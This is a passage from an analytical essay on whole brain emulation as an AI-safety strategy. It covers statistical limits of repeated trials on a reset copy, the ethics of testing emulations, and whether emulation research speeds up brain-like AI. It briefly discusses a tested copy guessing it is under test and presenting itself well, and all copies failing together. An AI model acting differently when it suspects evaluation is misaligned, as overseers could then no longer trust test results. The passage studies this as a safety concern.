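Researchers would almost certainly start with animals. They can record far more of a mouse's brain than of a person's before scanning it. They could teach a mouse a route through a maze, scan its brain, and test whether the copy knows the route. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for an individual emulation of an animal is that people who know the animal should be able to recognise the emulation as that animal. To test the plasticity rules, researchers could train the copy on something new and compare its learning with that of the original's living littermates.

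A long run of faithful mouse emulations would be strong evidence that the scanning and modelling methods work. Drug companies likewise test new drugs on animals before giving them to people. But tests on mice can't show whether the methods preserve honesty, or any other trait that depends on parts of the brain that differ greatly between mice and humans. At some point the researchers would have to scan a person without knowing whether the methods work on humans.

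### What 3,000 clean trials can prove

Salamon's bribery test, in which researchers reload the same saved copy for each trial, would also work for whole working days. Suppose they run the copy through *n* slightly different days and it never does anything unacceptable. If the true chance of failure in a day is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. For large *n* it works out at

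p ≈ 3/n

If an emulation completes 3,000 one-day trials without a failure, researchers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one day in 1,000, a result statisticians call the rule of three. That rate might be acceptable for a single worker, depending on what counts as a failure. But emulations are attractive partly because people can run many of them, and 1,000 copies that each fail once in 1,000 days would produce about one failure a day.

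More trials would help. To show that 1,000 copies would together fail no more than about once a year, researchers would need roughly 1.1 million days of experience without a failure, or 3,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at 1,000 times human speed, that would take just over a day. Splitting the same 3,000 years into 3,000 year-long trials would be better, because these would also catch a copy that drifts slowly. So if the hardware is fast enough, the number of trials isn't the main problem.

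The main problem is that the formula assumes the trials resemble the days the copy will face. Suppose 1% of real working days involve a situation the testers never thought of, and the copy fails on 10% of those days. It would then fail on one real day in 1,000, but it could pass a billion trials without failing. Unforeseen situations would probably be common, because copies would be most valuable for work that nobody has done before, such as supervising an AI more capable than any tested so far.

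Speed also makes the trials less realistic. At 1,000 times human speed, a copy would wait almost 17 hours for a living colleague to answer a question after one minute. Fast trials would therefore have to use simulated colleagues or other copies, and the tested copy might notice the difference. Linssen and Koene point out that people who take tests have reasons to make themselves look good, although a well-designed test can detect some inconsistent answers. Resetting the copy stops it from learning the test through practice, but it could still guess on the first attempt that it is being tested.

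The copies might also all fail at once, because copies that start from one saved state share the same weaknesses. An argument that persuades one to do something terrible may persuade them all. An average of one failure a day could mean 999 days with no failures, followed by a day on which all 1,000 copies fail. The rule of three limits only the average, but if the copies control something dangerous, the risk of many failing together matters more.

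The calculation would give the same bound for a language model that got the same results in the same trials. An emulation's supposed advantage is that the original person's character is further evidence of how the copy will behave in untested situations. But that evidence counts only if the copy is faithful, and behavioural tests alone can't establish that. Testers who also understood the relevant circuits could check some of the causes of good behaviour directly, which is the best reason to expect that a careful project would not stay ignorant of how minds work for long.

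### Testing something that may be a person

An emulation may be able to experience the tests run on it. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for deciding how to treat virtual animals. BioEdge quotes him as saying that people should "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties" as the original. By this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse.

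In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says researchers might give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out the pain system. This would be kind, but it would make the animals worse evidence that the method works. Pain shapes what an animal learns and avoids, so an emulated mouse that can't feel it is not a faithful copy of the original. To validate the whole brain, researchers would have to run it with a working pain system at some point.

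Failures in human trials would be more serious. Sandberg thinks flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that researchers have a duty to look after. It might be wrong to switch them off, and he is unsure whether researchers could put them into storage and try again. If researchers worked through repeated failures, as software teams do, they might end up with many such emulations to care for.

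The 3,000 one-day trials would put even a healthy copy through more than eight years of experience in total, much of it spent facing threats, bribes and emergencies. The researchers would erase each day afterwards. Sandberg notes that losing the time since the last backup doesn't seem as bad as ordinary death, because the person continues. But a day of terror is still bad for whoever lives through it, even if no one remembers it later.

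A volunteer could agree to all this before the scan. But the current ethics of self-experimentation forbids some experiments even when the subject consents, and Sandberg leaves open whether it should apply to a copy that researchers can restore. The volunteer would also have to consent to deception only in general terms, because a copy that knew exactly what it had agreed to would recognise the tests. The copy might then change its mind. If it asked the team to stop after 100 days without a failure, and the team agreed, the team could claim only that the copy fails on fewer than about 3% of days, which for 1,000 copies would allow about 30 failures a day.

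## Would emulation research help others build AI first?

A team that checks its emulation carefully will learn a lot about what the parts of a brain do. Its results could help other people build AI without copying a brain. The safety argument's fourth premise is that the team will finish before anyone builds more dangerous AI, or at least won't help anyone build it. Some people who would welcome a finished emulation still oppose working towards one because they think this premise is false.

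### Three inputs with two uses

Salamon raised the problem herself in 2011. Emulation needs fast computers, brain imaging, and computational neuroscience, which is the modelling work needed to interpret the images. She thought that hardware would be hard to influence, that imaging could be automated, and that computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck. Funders could speed up computational neuroscience by paying for more research. But all three inputs also speed up brain-like AI, and she didn't know whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more.

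If her guess about the bottleneck is right, the problem is harder. A scan of one woman's brain mostly records facts about that woman, which are of little use to an AI developer. But computational neuroscientists study how neurons process information and learn, which a designer of brain-like AI would want to know. If extra money helps emulation most in this field, it probably also helps AI development most there.

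Later that year, participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit considered whether anyone should try to speed up emulation. They put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI designed from scratch came first. At those odds, an emulation wouldn't have to be very safe to be an improvement. Yet their collective best guess was that humanity should not accelerate the technology, mainly because they thought that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines of some kind sooner, and that an earlier arrival would lower the chance of a good outcome.

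According to the workshop's report, its way of collecting expert opinion had many shortcomings, so the 14% mainly shows how worried this group was. The report's advice need not contradict the 2009 poll, which favoured emulation, because someone can believe both that emulation would be safer if it arrived and that trying to hurry it would make things worse.

One reader of the report asked whether the same reasoning would count against accelerating AI designed from scratch, and someone from the Singularity Institute answered that it would. The workshop's argument therefore applies to anything that makes powerful AI arrive sooner. To overcome this argument, emulation research would have to do enough good to make up for the lost time.

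Another reader doubted the report's expectation that brain-like AI would come before emulation. He argued that someone with a good model of a neuron is about as far from brain-like AI as an engineer with a transistor is from any other AI. Someone replied that evolution has already adapted neurons for producing intelligence, and that researchers have a working example of how to put them together. Some of the brain's subsystems are also simpler than others, so people will probably be able to simulate those first.

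### Why Bostrom ranked brain-like AI last

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for cases where developing one technology tends to produce another, either because the second is a necessary step toward the first or because it is an obvious next use of it. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading guide to the relevant chapter, applies the term to emulation because people who try to build an emulation may get brain-like AI instead.

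Bostrom thought emulation research was likely to lead to brain-like AI before anyone made even a crude emulation, and that this would be the worst result. For the sake of argument, he ranked emulation best, AI designed from scratch second and brain-like AI last. A world that aimed for emulation could then end up with brain-like AI, when it could have had the second-best option by aiming for AI designed from scratch.

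Bostrom had two reasons for putting brain-like AI last. First, people who copy features from a brain can succeed without understanding what they have built. In his article for The Conversation, he compared them to a student who passes an exam by copying a classmate's answers. Designers who start from first principles are more likely to have to understand their system deeply, and might even be able to prove theorems about how it will behave. Second, brain-like AI would not have human motives by default. The makers of an emulation also copy without understanding, but they copy a person's motives too.

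This ranking has weakened since 2014 because it compared brain-like AI with AI whose designers understood how it worked. Companies have instead made today's language models by training enormous networks whose workings they can't explain. Bostrom had warned about this possibility. He disliked both brain-like AI and methods that rely on brute computing power because people could make them work without understanding them. So AI built with the help of brain research might be no more mysterious than the AI that companies are building anyway. It could still be more dangerous, since language models learn from human writing and a brain-like system might not. But the argument that spillover makes AI worse now depends on details of a system nobody has designed, unlike the workshop's argument that spillover makes AI arrive sooner.

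### The cortex may be the easy part

Byrnes has a more specific reason to expect brain-like AI before emulation. He thinks the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning method, so researchers who understood how it works in one place would understand most of how it works everywhere. He says the hypothalamus and brainstem instead contain a few thousand small groups of neurons with their own jobs, such as tracking loneliness, and that a handful of laboratories carefully describe about ten more groups each year. At that rate, describing 3,000 groups would take 300 years.

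An emulation needs both kinds of brain tissue, but an AI developer needs only the learning method and can supply whatever goals are convenient. If Byrnes is right, researchers will learn what makes a brain capable long before they learn what makes it humane or can copy a whole person.

Researchers would tend to model the parts in the same order for practical reasons. The cortex lies near the surface, where instruments can reach it, and its circuits repeat, so a good model of one patch may work for many others. The deeper regions are harder to reach, and their circuits repeat less.

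Emulating animals first may also help others build AI. A careful team would emulate mice before people, but a mouse has a cortex too. In an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one commenter argued that nobody would need a human brain to get the brain's "technology", because a human cortex may be mainly a larger version of a small one. If so, a successful mouse emulation would give AI developers a working example of the learning method they wanted, and they could try to enlarge it without waiting for anyone to scan a person.

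All this depends on Byrnes's view that the cortex is fairly uniform and that its method is simple enough for people to find. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for decades and haven't found the method. Byrnes would reply that they also haven't come close to copying a cortex, and his argument only requires that finding the method be easier than copying the cortex.

### Why half an emulation could be worse than none

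The essay that calls emulation research net harmful, written in 2026, makes the most general version of the spillover argument. It doesn't depend on a theory of the cortex. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Superhuman AI would most likely wipe out humanity if people built it soon, so bringing it forward does great harm.
2. A human emulation has to reproduce many different features of the brain, and some are far harder to reproduce than others.
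3. Researchers will therefore be able to make partial emulations long before they can make a whole one.
4. AI developers will learn about the partial emulations, or about the methods for making them, and will use them to build more capable AI.
5. That AI won't have a person's values, because a partial emulation doesn't contain enough of a person.
6. A project that makes real progress is still much more likely to get stuck partway than to finish.

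The author concludes that emulation research does harm by default, although a finished emulation would be very valuable. Solving only 5% to 95% of the problems would be quite bad, leaving the world worse off than solving none of them.

The author uses the 5% and 95% to describe a curve and doesn't derive them from data. The curve falls as soon as a project has something AI developers can use, and rises above zero only when the project has a copy faithful enough to trust. Oddly, this implies that nobody should start such a project, but that a team that has already given away everything dangerous might as well finish, because stopping wouldn't undo the harm. The author accepts something close to this: a race to finish an emulation could be worth trying if another group had worked out the brain's dangerous methods but had not yet turned them into powerful AI.

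The first step is more extreme than the argument needs. The author thinks it would be enough for AI to be safer if it arrives later. Few people would dispute that the brain has easy and hard parts. Most of the disagreement is about the third and fourth steps, which concern how early the useful results appear and how much they help.

Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, suggested that emulation research might produce usable results only at the end. Most technologies improve smoothly, but she argued that emulation is more like stealing a technology than developing one. She compared it to opening a locked box in which an advanced civilisation had left its nanotechnology. People could spend years improving their lock-picking tools without gaining any nanotechnology, then open the box and get all of it at once. If emulating brains is like this, a project that is 90% finished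 has produced nothing for anyone to misuse.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Grace that looking at brains and copying them are two ends of a continuum. As people learned more, they could make emulations cheaper, reproduce particular human abilities, or extract principles that help with other AI. He thought this made a sudden leap to emulation less likely and a gradual speed-up of AI more likely. But he could also imagine neuroscientists still understanding very little when scanners and computers became good enough to make and run a copy, in which case the leap could be huge.

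Christiano's second scenario is the black-box emulation that this safety argument depends on. It requires progress to come almost entirely from better equipment rather than better ideas. The history of genome sequencing gives some support for this possibility. A participant in the same discussion noted that the Human Genome Project spent most of its time improving its machines, then sequenced the largest share of the genome in its final year. Brain data might also arrive late.

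A scanner that can read a whole brain can read a piece of one first, and someone will want to look at it. Similarly, the net-harm essay argues that a team that knows how to copy a whole brain also knows how to copy a small chunk of cortex, even if it never tries to understand how either works. An AI company could take the chunk, make more of it and train it. So if the copying method is what's useful to AI companies, the team's ignorance won't stop them from using it.

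Schons, who supports emulation research, counts this kind of borrowing among its benefits. He compares brain models to laboratory tools, such as pipettes, that helped scientists find useful drugs and materials in nature. Accurate models would let researchers study nature's solutions to computational problems, "so that we might deploy them elsewhere".

### Has AI learned much from the brain so far?

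There is little evidence that brain research has helped AI developers, though one might expect it to have done so already if it were so useful to them. Artificial neural networks descend from a model of the neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in the 1940s. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the historian Matthew Cobb calls that model "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired.

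*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo by an author who is sceptical of emulation, reviews the better-known examples of neuroscience influencing AI and finds most of them weak. One is temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns by comparing its successive predictions of reward. Neuroscientists reported that dopamine neurons behave similarly in 1997, nearly a decade after Richard Sutton had developed the method from psychology and mathematics. The influence of research on the visual system is more convincing for image-recognition networks. But even these networks had many artificial neurons sharing exactly the same connection strengths from the start, which real brains can't do. Most improvements of the last decade, such as better training recipes and better data, did not come from neuroscience.

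Bostrom was more impressed by the record. He listed artificial neurons, reinforcement learning and several methods in robotics as ideas that came from the study of brains, minds or animals. He also listed questions that further study might answer, such as how brains store structured information in memory, and whether the cortex has a standard unit that learns in a standard way.

The net-harm essay accepts that AI has gained little from neuroscience, but says this doesn't affect its argument. Neuroscience is hard and hasn't got very far, so it has had little to offer. A project close to a human emulation would have got much further, and would have far more to offer.

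This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument hard to test. If past neuroscience had helped AI a lot, that would count as evidence of spillover, yet the fact that it helped little doesn't count as evidence against it. Cobb's complaint may support the critics more than it first appears to, because a wrong model of the neuron still started the line of research that led to today's AI. AI developers can use an idea that works even if it describes the brain inaccurately, and they might find one while an emulation team still considers its models hopelessly crude.

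### A file that everyone can read and nobody understands

Language models suggest another reason emulation research might not help AI developers. Anyone with a copy of a model's file can read or change any number in it and watch every step of the calculation. Researchers have had this access for years and still can't explain most of what the models do. The microprocessor study found a similar gap between access and understanding in a much simpler system. A brain emulation would be larger and messier than either, so developers might study one for a long time without learning anything they could use.

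That is a good reply to people who expect an emulation to reveal the principles of thought as soon as it runs, but it works less well against other kinds of spillover. AI companies have improved language models enormously without understanding them, by making them bigger, training them on more data, and keeping the changes that helped. They could treat a patch of emulated cortex the same way and build a more powerful system from it without understanding how it works.

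Byrnes thinks this kind of borrowing would take far too much computing power, and he worries more that people will come to understand the learning method. He also distinguishes what a brain knows from its ability to work out something new. A low-quality copy with only the knowledge would not worry him much, because language models already use existing knowledge well. He thinks the dangerous result would be an explanation of how the cortex makes discoveries. A team that never found one would have less to leak than the net-harm essay suggests, even if it had petabytes of data.

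### One day for $100 million

The 2026 memo also tries to measure the spillover. Suppose someone spends $100 million on emulation research before powerful AI arrives. The calculation multiplies two fractions:

speed-up = (neuroscience's share of AI progress) × (this project's share of a year's relevant neuroscience)

For neuroscience's share of AI progress, the memo uses 3%. Counting famous breakthroughs gives 20% over the whole history of AI if one is generous, about 5% over the past 15 years, and close to nothing over the past five. For the project's share, the memo uses 7%, because the world spends perhaps $1–2 billion a year on neuroscience that deals with how brains compute. So the central estimate is

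3% × 7% = 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days

The low estimate is 0.2 days, and the high estimate, which allows for a sudden discovery, is 4 days. If neuroscience has a 20% chance per decade of supplying an insight that brings AI forward by five years, then on average it contributes one year per decade, or 10%.

The estimate is about a day in total, not a day for each year until powerful AI, even though the memo's table labels these figures "per year of AI timeline". A longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute, but it also makes $100 million a smaller share of everything spent in the meantime, and the two effects cancel.

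According to the memo, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendix that contains this calculation, and the appendix is less polished than the main text. The method treats emulation research as an average sample of neuroscience, which is a bigger problem than any of the individual numbers. The critics' whole complaint is that it isn't average, because ordinary neuroscience is unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon, while a project aimed at emulation has to produce them if it succeeds. The method also assumes that every $100 million does the same amount of harm, whether it pays for the first brain slices or for the last missing piece of the cortex's learning method.

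Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars. If the memo's estimate grew in proportion to the budget, $10 billion would bring AI forward by about 80 days, or by more than a year on the high estimate. These figures are rough, but they are more relevant to the plan to build a trustworthy copy, because $100 million will not be enough to build one.

### Which number decides the answer?

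A small model shows how these estimates fit together. Let the value of a project be its effect on the chance that the arrival of powerful AI goes well, in percentage points:

value = s × B − A × c

Here *s* is the chance that the project finishes a faithful copy in time to help, and *B* is how much such a copy would raise the chance of a good outcome. *A* is the average number of years by which the project brings powerful AI forward, across all outcomes of the project, including those in which nothing leaks. *c* is the harm from losing one year of preparation.

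The numbers that follow are illustrations. Suppose B is 30 points. It should be well below 100, because a world with emulations would still have to deal with AI designed from scratch later. Bostrom stresses that people who choose emulation first face two dangerous transitions instead of one, although the second may be safer for having emulations around. Suppose also that each lost year costs 3 points. A project with a 5% chance of finishing in time that brings AI forward by one year then has a value of

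0.05 × 30 − 1 × 3 = −1.5 points

The next table uses different values for the chance of success and the speed-up. The 80-day speed-up comes from the memo's central estimate for a $10 billion project, and the five-year speed-up comes from its example of a single important insight.

| AI arrives earlier by | 1% chance of success | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 days | −0.4 | +0.8 | +5.3 |
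| 1 year | −2.7 | −1.5 | +3.0 |
| 5 years | −14.7 | −13.5 | −9.0 |

Both variables matter, but the speed-up affects the result more. Raising it from 80 days to five years turns every positive number in the table negative. At 80 days, the project needs only about a 2% chance of success to break even. At one year it needs 10%, and at five years it needs 50%, which is far too optimistic for any emulation project that exists today. People can therefore agree about almost everything else, including how good a finished emulation would be, and still reach opposite conclusions about emulation research because they disagree about A.

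Brain research also can't bring powerful AI forward by more than the time left until it would arrive anyway. If that is two years, research that takes a decade to produce anything can't bring it forward at all. But a short wait makes the emulation less likely to be ready in time, so the research becomes less useful as well as less harmful.

Small projects need the same comparison. The memo's author calls a speed-up of one day "essentially negligible", but estimates that $100 million of emulation research would reduce the chance of catastrophe by only about 0.0003 percentage points. The benefit is so small mainly because emulations would help only in an unlikely world where governments had halted AI and the halt lasted just long enough. If losing a year of preparation raises the chance of catastrophe by 3 points, a speed-up of 0.8 days raises it by about 0.0066 points, which is roughly 20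 times the benefit. The research would reduce the overall risk only if losing a whole year raised it by less than about 0.14 points. On the memo's own figures, then, the small size of the speed-up doesn't settle whether the research is worth doing.

Bostrom reached a similar balance without numbers. As *Superintelligence 27* summarises his view, promoting emulation makes more sense for people who are pessimistic about controlling AI, who worry less about brain-like AI and a second transition, and who expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. In the model, these views correspond to a large B, a small A, and a larger s than people who think AI is far ahead would choose.

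### Who would use the results?

Even a very useful discovery would do no harm if AI developers ignored it. Until recently, they mostly ignored neuroscience, and the memo takes this as evidence that they had little to gain from it. It argues that if brain research were a bargain, an industry that spends $100–200 billion a year on research would be moving tens of billions into it.

Some investors have now committed money. In April, Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Thomas Reardon, who led the work on Meta's Neural Band, was raising money for a company called Flourish. In June, SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reported that the company had raised $500 million at the valuation it wanted. About a fifth came from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the other investors included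 GV, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Flourish's stated aim is to build AI that needs much less electricity. According to the company, a data-centre graphics card needs about 30 times as much energy to process information as a human brain. The net-harm essay quotes one of the company's neuroscientists as saying that it wants to collect data at several scales to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". Although Flourish isn't trying to copy a person, it would have an obvious use for cheaper scanners or better neuron models. It also has more than ten times the money that the world spends on emulation in a year. According to the memo, that yearly spending is in the low tens of millions of dollars.

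Flourish makes spillover more likely because it is a well-funded company that wants the kind of results an emulation project would produce. Lower energy use is no protection either, because a company that can run the same AI on a thirtieth of the electricity can run more of it.

Yet Flourish also weakens the case against emulation research. If the company would find the brain's learning method by itself in a few years, an emulation project that leaked the same method would bring AI forward by a few years at most. Byrnes similarly doubts that scanning a whole brain would reveal anything important about a patch of cortex that some laboratory hadn't already measured on a small grant. Thousands of studies have already described the circuits of the cortex, and there are atlases of gene activity for the cell types in a mouse's cortex. The essay replies that other people's recklessness doesn't make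 the research safe. An especially talented team that tried something others thought impossible might get further than Flourish, and its findings would then be available to everyone.

Investors believe in Flourish's idea, but Flourish has not yet shown that it works. If it produces AI that beats ordinary language models by copying something from the cortex, the memo's 3% will look far too low. If it spends the $500 million without producing such AI, it will be harder to justify expecting large spillover from a much smaller field.

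### If an emulation could do what AI can't

Some supporters of emulation might accept that language models are impressive but still hope that a copied human could do something the models can't, such as the deep, original thinking that a theory of AI safety may require. The net-harm essay argues that this hope leads to a dilemma. If emulations have no important ability that AI lacks, they are hardly worth the trouble. If they do have one, it must come from something in the brain, and the team will have learned to reproduce at least part of it before they can reproduce a whole person. AI developers could then use that part.

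The author applies the same reasoning to a copy without long-term learning. Leaving out learning would avoid revealing how the brain learns, but it would also remove most of the reason to build the copy. To add learning, the team has to find out how neurons change over hours and days, which is the knowledge it hoped to keep from AI developers.

This dilemma is convincing for abilities. It is hard to think of a mental skill that would appear only when the last piece of a brain was in place, and an AI developer would find even a partial version of the skill useful.

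The case for copying a particular person, however, depends on people having better reasons to trust the copy than to trust other AI, not on the copy being cleverer. A copy of an honest woman might be no better at mathematics than a language model and still be worth having, because someone has to check the language model's work. Her honesty may also depend on so much of her brain that no part would be useful to AI developers without the rest. Even if they could extract her honesty, few people would object.

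So the dilemma doesn't rule out emulations whose only advantage is their character. But their supporters can't rely on them for brilliant new ideas that AI couldn't have, since whatever makes those ideas possible would probably have reached AI companies first. Character also isn't easier to copy just because it is harmless. The honest woman must learn and reason well enough to check difficult work, so a team that wanted only her honesty would still have to reproduce the cortex's learning method.

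## Can the research be arranged so that less of it helps AI developers?

People who worry about spillover can still pursue emulation. A team could refuse to study what it copies, work in secret, leave learning out of the emulation, or stop once it has a wiring map. Funders could also pay for tools that help emulation more than they help brain-like AI. All of these options have drawbacks, and their value depends on what other laboratories are doing, because there is little point in withholding a result that somebody else is about to publish.

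### Copying everything and studying nothing

In the purest black-box project, a team would scan a whole brain and run the copy without looking for any principles behind it. If the copy failed, the team would dissolve and share nothing. The net-harm essay accepts that this is possible in theory. With a scanner that recorded every atom and a computer that could simulate them all, a team could go straight from no emulation to a complete one.

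Real teams have neither, so they would have to fill gaps by training, build models of single neurons, and test their methods on small pieces of tissue. The essay also points out that people who think emulation is feasible usually defend this view by proposing shortcuts, which move a project away from pure copying. For example, a team that models one type of neuron and reuses the model a million times has learned something general about brains.

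At a Foresight Institute workshop, a researcher known as davidad presented one of the plans closest to pure copying. A participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written discussion of the plan, thought the main obstacle was barcoding the proteins in neurons' membranes, which means giving each kind a label that a scanner can read. These proteins include the receptors and ion channels that a wiring diagram leaves out.

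A barcoding method that works on a whole brain would also work on a cubic millimetre of cortex, and engineers would try it there first. So the team would be able to copy a useful piece of brain long before it could copy a person. Dissolving the project wouldn't erase what its staff had learned. If 100 engineers spent ten years learning to copy cortex and then lost their jobs, AI companies would be obvious employers. Just hearing that a method had worked might also help outsiders, because they would know it was worth trying to reinvent.

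A copy-only project therefore protects the world only if nobody else studies what the team refuses to study. Byrnes isn't very worried about this, because he thinks an emulation nobody understands would need far too much computing power to be practical. If he is right, pure copying reveals little to AI developers, but it doesn't produce a useful emulation either.

A commenter on *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* suggested having an AI reverse-engineer the brain and then obfuscate the emulation, which means scrambling the program so that it behaves as before but is very hard to read. This could produce the unreadable file that Byrnes wishes for, and it would hinder a thief who stole only that file. But the AI would have worked out a readable version first, and the AI's owners could use that to build something else. The plan also needs an AI better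 at neuroscience than people, so it can't produce an emulation before powerful AI exists.

### One secret project

A single well-funded team could do all the research in secret and reveal nothing until it had a trustworthy copy. Byrnes agrees that emulation could come first if the project were enormous, perfectly secret and had unlimited time.

An enormous project would be hard to hide. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that seven electron microscopes ran for a year to image the nervous system of one male fly, which is the size of a poppy seed and has 166,700 neurons. A human brain has about 516,000 times as many. At the same speed per neuron, imaging it would take

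7 × 516,000 ≈ 3.6 million microscope-years

Nobody would attempt this with today's microscopes, but even much faster ones might fill the giant warehouses that Byrnes imagines. A secret project would also have to recruit from a field that works in the open. Five groups led the work on the male fly, including Google Research, which belongs to a leading AI developer. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, and he now wants to make the technology available across biology, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

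Scanning in the open and keeping only the models secret would be more practical. This would take fewer people, but they would work on the hardest problems without outside help. The net-harm essay compares this with the history of AI safety research, where it argues that researchers who shared their ideas sped up AI, while those who kept to themselves were too isolated to solve the problem. An emulation team would need outsiders most when checking whether its copy was faithful. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to know who controlled the copies once they were running.

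The secret would be easier to keep if it didn't have to last long. Byrnes imagines that complete maps of human brains are already stored when researchers work out how the cortex learns. Emulation and brain-like AI would then become possible at almost the same time, and a team with very good secrecy and some luck might get a few years in which only emulations existed.

He also gives reasons why the emulation might still come years later. The scan might have missed something essential. The best way to run the brain's learning method on a chip might differ from the way neurons run it, in which case the team would have to translate a person's memories into a new format, perhaps with losses. A team that wants a faithful copy also can't replace a part it doesn't understand with an artificial one, as developers of brain-like AI can.

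Secrecy also does little good if a competitor is close to the same discovery. Flourish, the brain-inspired AI startup, is looking for the brain's learning method too. If it were two years behind the secret team, perfect secrecy would keep the method from AI developers for only two years.

### A copy that cannot learn

A team could also leave out the slow chemistry that changes neurons over minutes and days. Supporters argue that large brains do their important moment-to-moment work with fast electrical signals, because chemical signals are too slow. If so, a team could copy the electrical activity of a whole person without finding out how the brain learns.

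The net-harm essay's author expects an electrical copy to be accurate for perhaps 30 seconds, but not for ten minutes, and so to offer little that language models don't. But the author accepts that such a copy might turn out to be useful and fairly easy to make, which would weaken the argument against emulation research.

A team could get long work out of short-lived copies by running them as a relay. Each copy starts from the same saved state, reads notes left by earlier copies, does a small part of the job and writes notes for the next. How well this works depends on how long each copy stays accurate. At 250 words a minute, a 30-second copy could read 125 words and would have no time left to think about them. An eight-hour copy could read 15,000 words in its first hour and work for the other seven. But a copy that stays accurate for eight hours probably needs much of the slow chemistry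 that the team wanted to leave out.

A commenter had proposed something similar, and the essay's author asked him whether he saw even a 20% chance that some arrangement of 30-second humans could save the world within five years. The author said the answer might determine whether emulation research based on wiring maps was harmful.

A copy that can't learn could still show how a particular person would react to many situations, which might help engineers specify human values. But according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, it isn't clear that emulations would reveal much about values that people couldn't learn more cheaply from humans and language models.

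Leaving out the brain's learning method protects against spillover only if AI developers need that method, and they already have their own. A company could train the frozen electrical copy, or just its cortex, with the methods it uses for other networks. The result might be a capable system that no longer behaved like the person. Byrnes would worry less about the frozen copy because it couldn't make new discoveries, but it would be hard to predict what the copy could do after this training.

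### Mapping the wiring first

Byrnes would rather have scientists work out the innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem before they work out how the cortex learns, ideally long before. Engineers would then know something about how brains produce compassion by the time anyone could build brain-like AI. If scientists understood the cortex first, people would experiment with its powerful learning method, and those who wanted to give an AI a drive to be kind wouldn't know how.

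He thinks neuroscience is going in the wrong order. Nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and the brain's other large learning systems to find out how a reward signal changes what an animal has learned. Far fewer study how the brain calculates the reward, except where a disease makes the question urgent. For example, scientists know a lot about the circuits behind hunger because of obesity.

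Byrnes expects better wiring maps to help most with the neglected regions. A map of an adult's cortex mostly shows what that person has learned. Like the file of numbers produced by training a language model, it doesn't directly show how the learning happened.

Laboratories have also studied the cortex far more closely than the hypothalamus and brainstem. A map of those deeper regions could help researchers decide which cell groups to study first, though it wouldn't by itself show which cells make people compassionate. Byrnes would like the maps to show receptors as well as wiring. He would also prefer maps of human brains, because he suspects that human social drives differ even from those of chimpanzees.

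The male fly map shows how wiring can narrow a search. According to Innovate UK, about 95% of the cells in the fly's brain are the same in both sexes, and the other 5% differ enough that they may drive behaviours such as courtship and egg laying. Biologists studying courtship can now start with that 5%, although they still need experiments to show what the cells do.

Byrnes also argues that AI developers have little use for knowledge of human drives. To build an AI that pursues a goal, a company has to choose what to reward and make the system good at getting the reward. It can do the second without knowing anything about compassion, because it can reward whatever is profitable. So research on human drives should do little to speed up AI. It also won't happen as a by-product of AI development, which is why he thinks somebody has to fund it deliberately.

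To put this idea into practice, Marblestone and Payne want the US government to spend $150 million over five years mapping the brains of five small mammals, with about $50 million going to equipment and $100 million to running costs. They chose a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat because these animals have very different social lives. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, for instance, while tree shrews are highly territorial. A circuit that all five share may do something basic, and one that only the vole has may be involved in its bonding.

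Their project would withhold nothing. Any AI laboratory could search the maps online, and the final year includes a workshop to plan medical uses and brain-inspired technology. They also hope the maps will help engineers design chips that use less energy. All this is reasonable for a public research project, but the project's safety then depends entirely on Byrnes being right about which knowledge is dangerous.

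The fly research gives some reason for doubt. Shiu's and Lappalainen's teams both turned fly wiring into working brain models, so if somebody publishes a complete mouse map, others will probably try to do the same with it. However, neither fly model can learn from experience, and Byrnes mainly worries about people discovering how brains learn.

The maps may also come too late. In 2023 Byrnes thought it was "not crazy to hope" for a complete human connectome in the 2030s. A software engineer at a Princeton brain-mapping laboratory replied that even a mouse connectome within roughly a decade was somewhat optimistic. By 2026 Byrnes was talking about a bare-bones human map in 2040, or in 2050 or later if funding was short or the technology proved difficult. Researchers would then need years to interpret it, so the plan depends on nobody building powerful AI before then, or on researchers learning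 enough from animal maps in the meantime.

### Where Byrnes and the net-harm essay's author disagree

Byrnes and the essay's author discussed wiring maps in 2026 and agreed that a project aimed at a true human emulation would probably do harm. Byrnes said that if someone announced such a project without giving details, he would guess it was harmful but would want to ask follow-up questions. But he thought some wiring maps made as part of emulation research were still well worth making.

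The author's argument is strong against projects that aim for complete emulation, because a team that succeeds will have made any dangerous discoveries along the way. A team that only maps the brain's wiring may never make them, and the author admitted not knowing whether such a map would help AI developers. Human cortex might have useful features that mouse cortex lacks, and even a poor emulation of human cortex might become capable after training.

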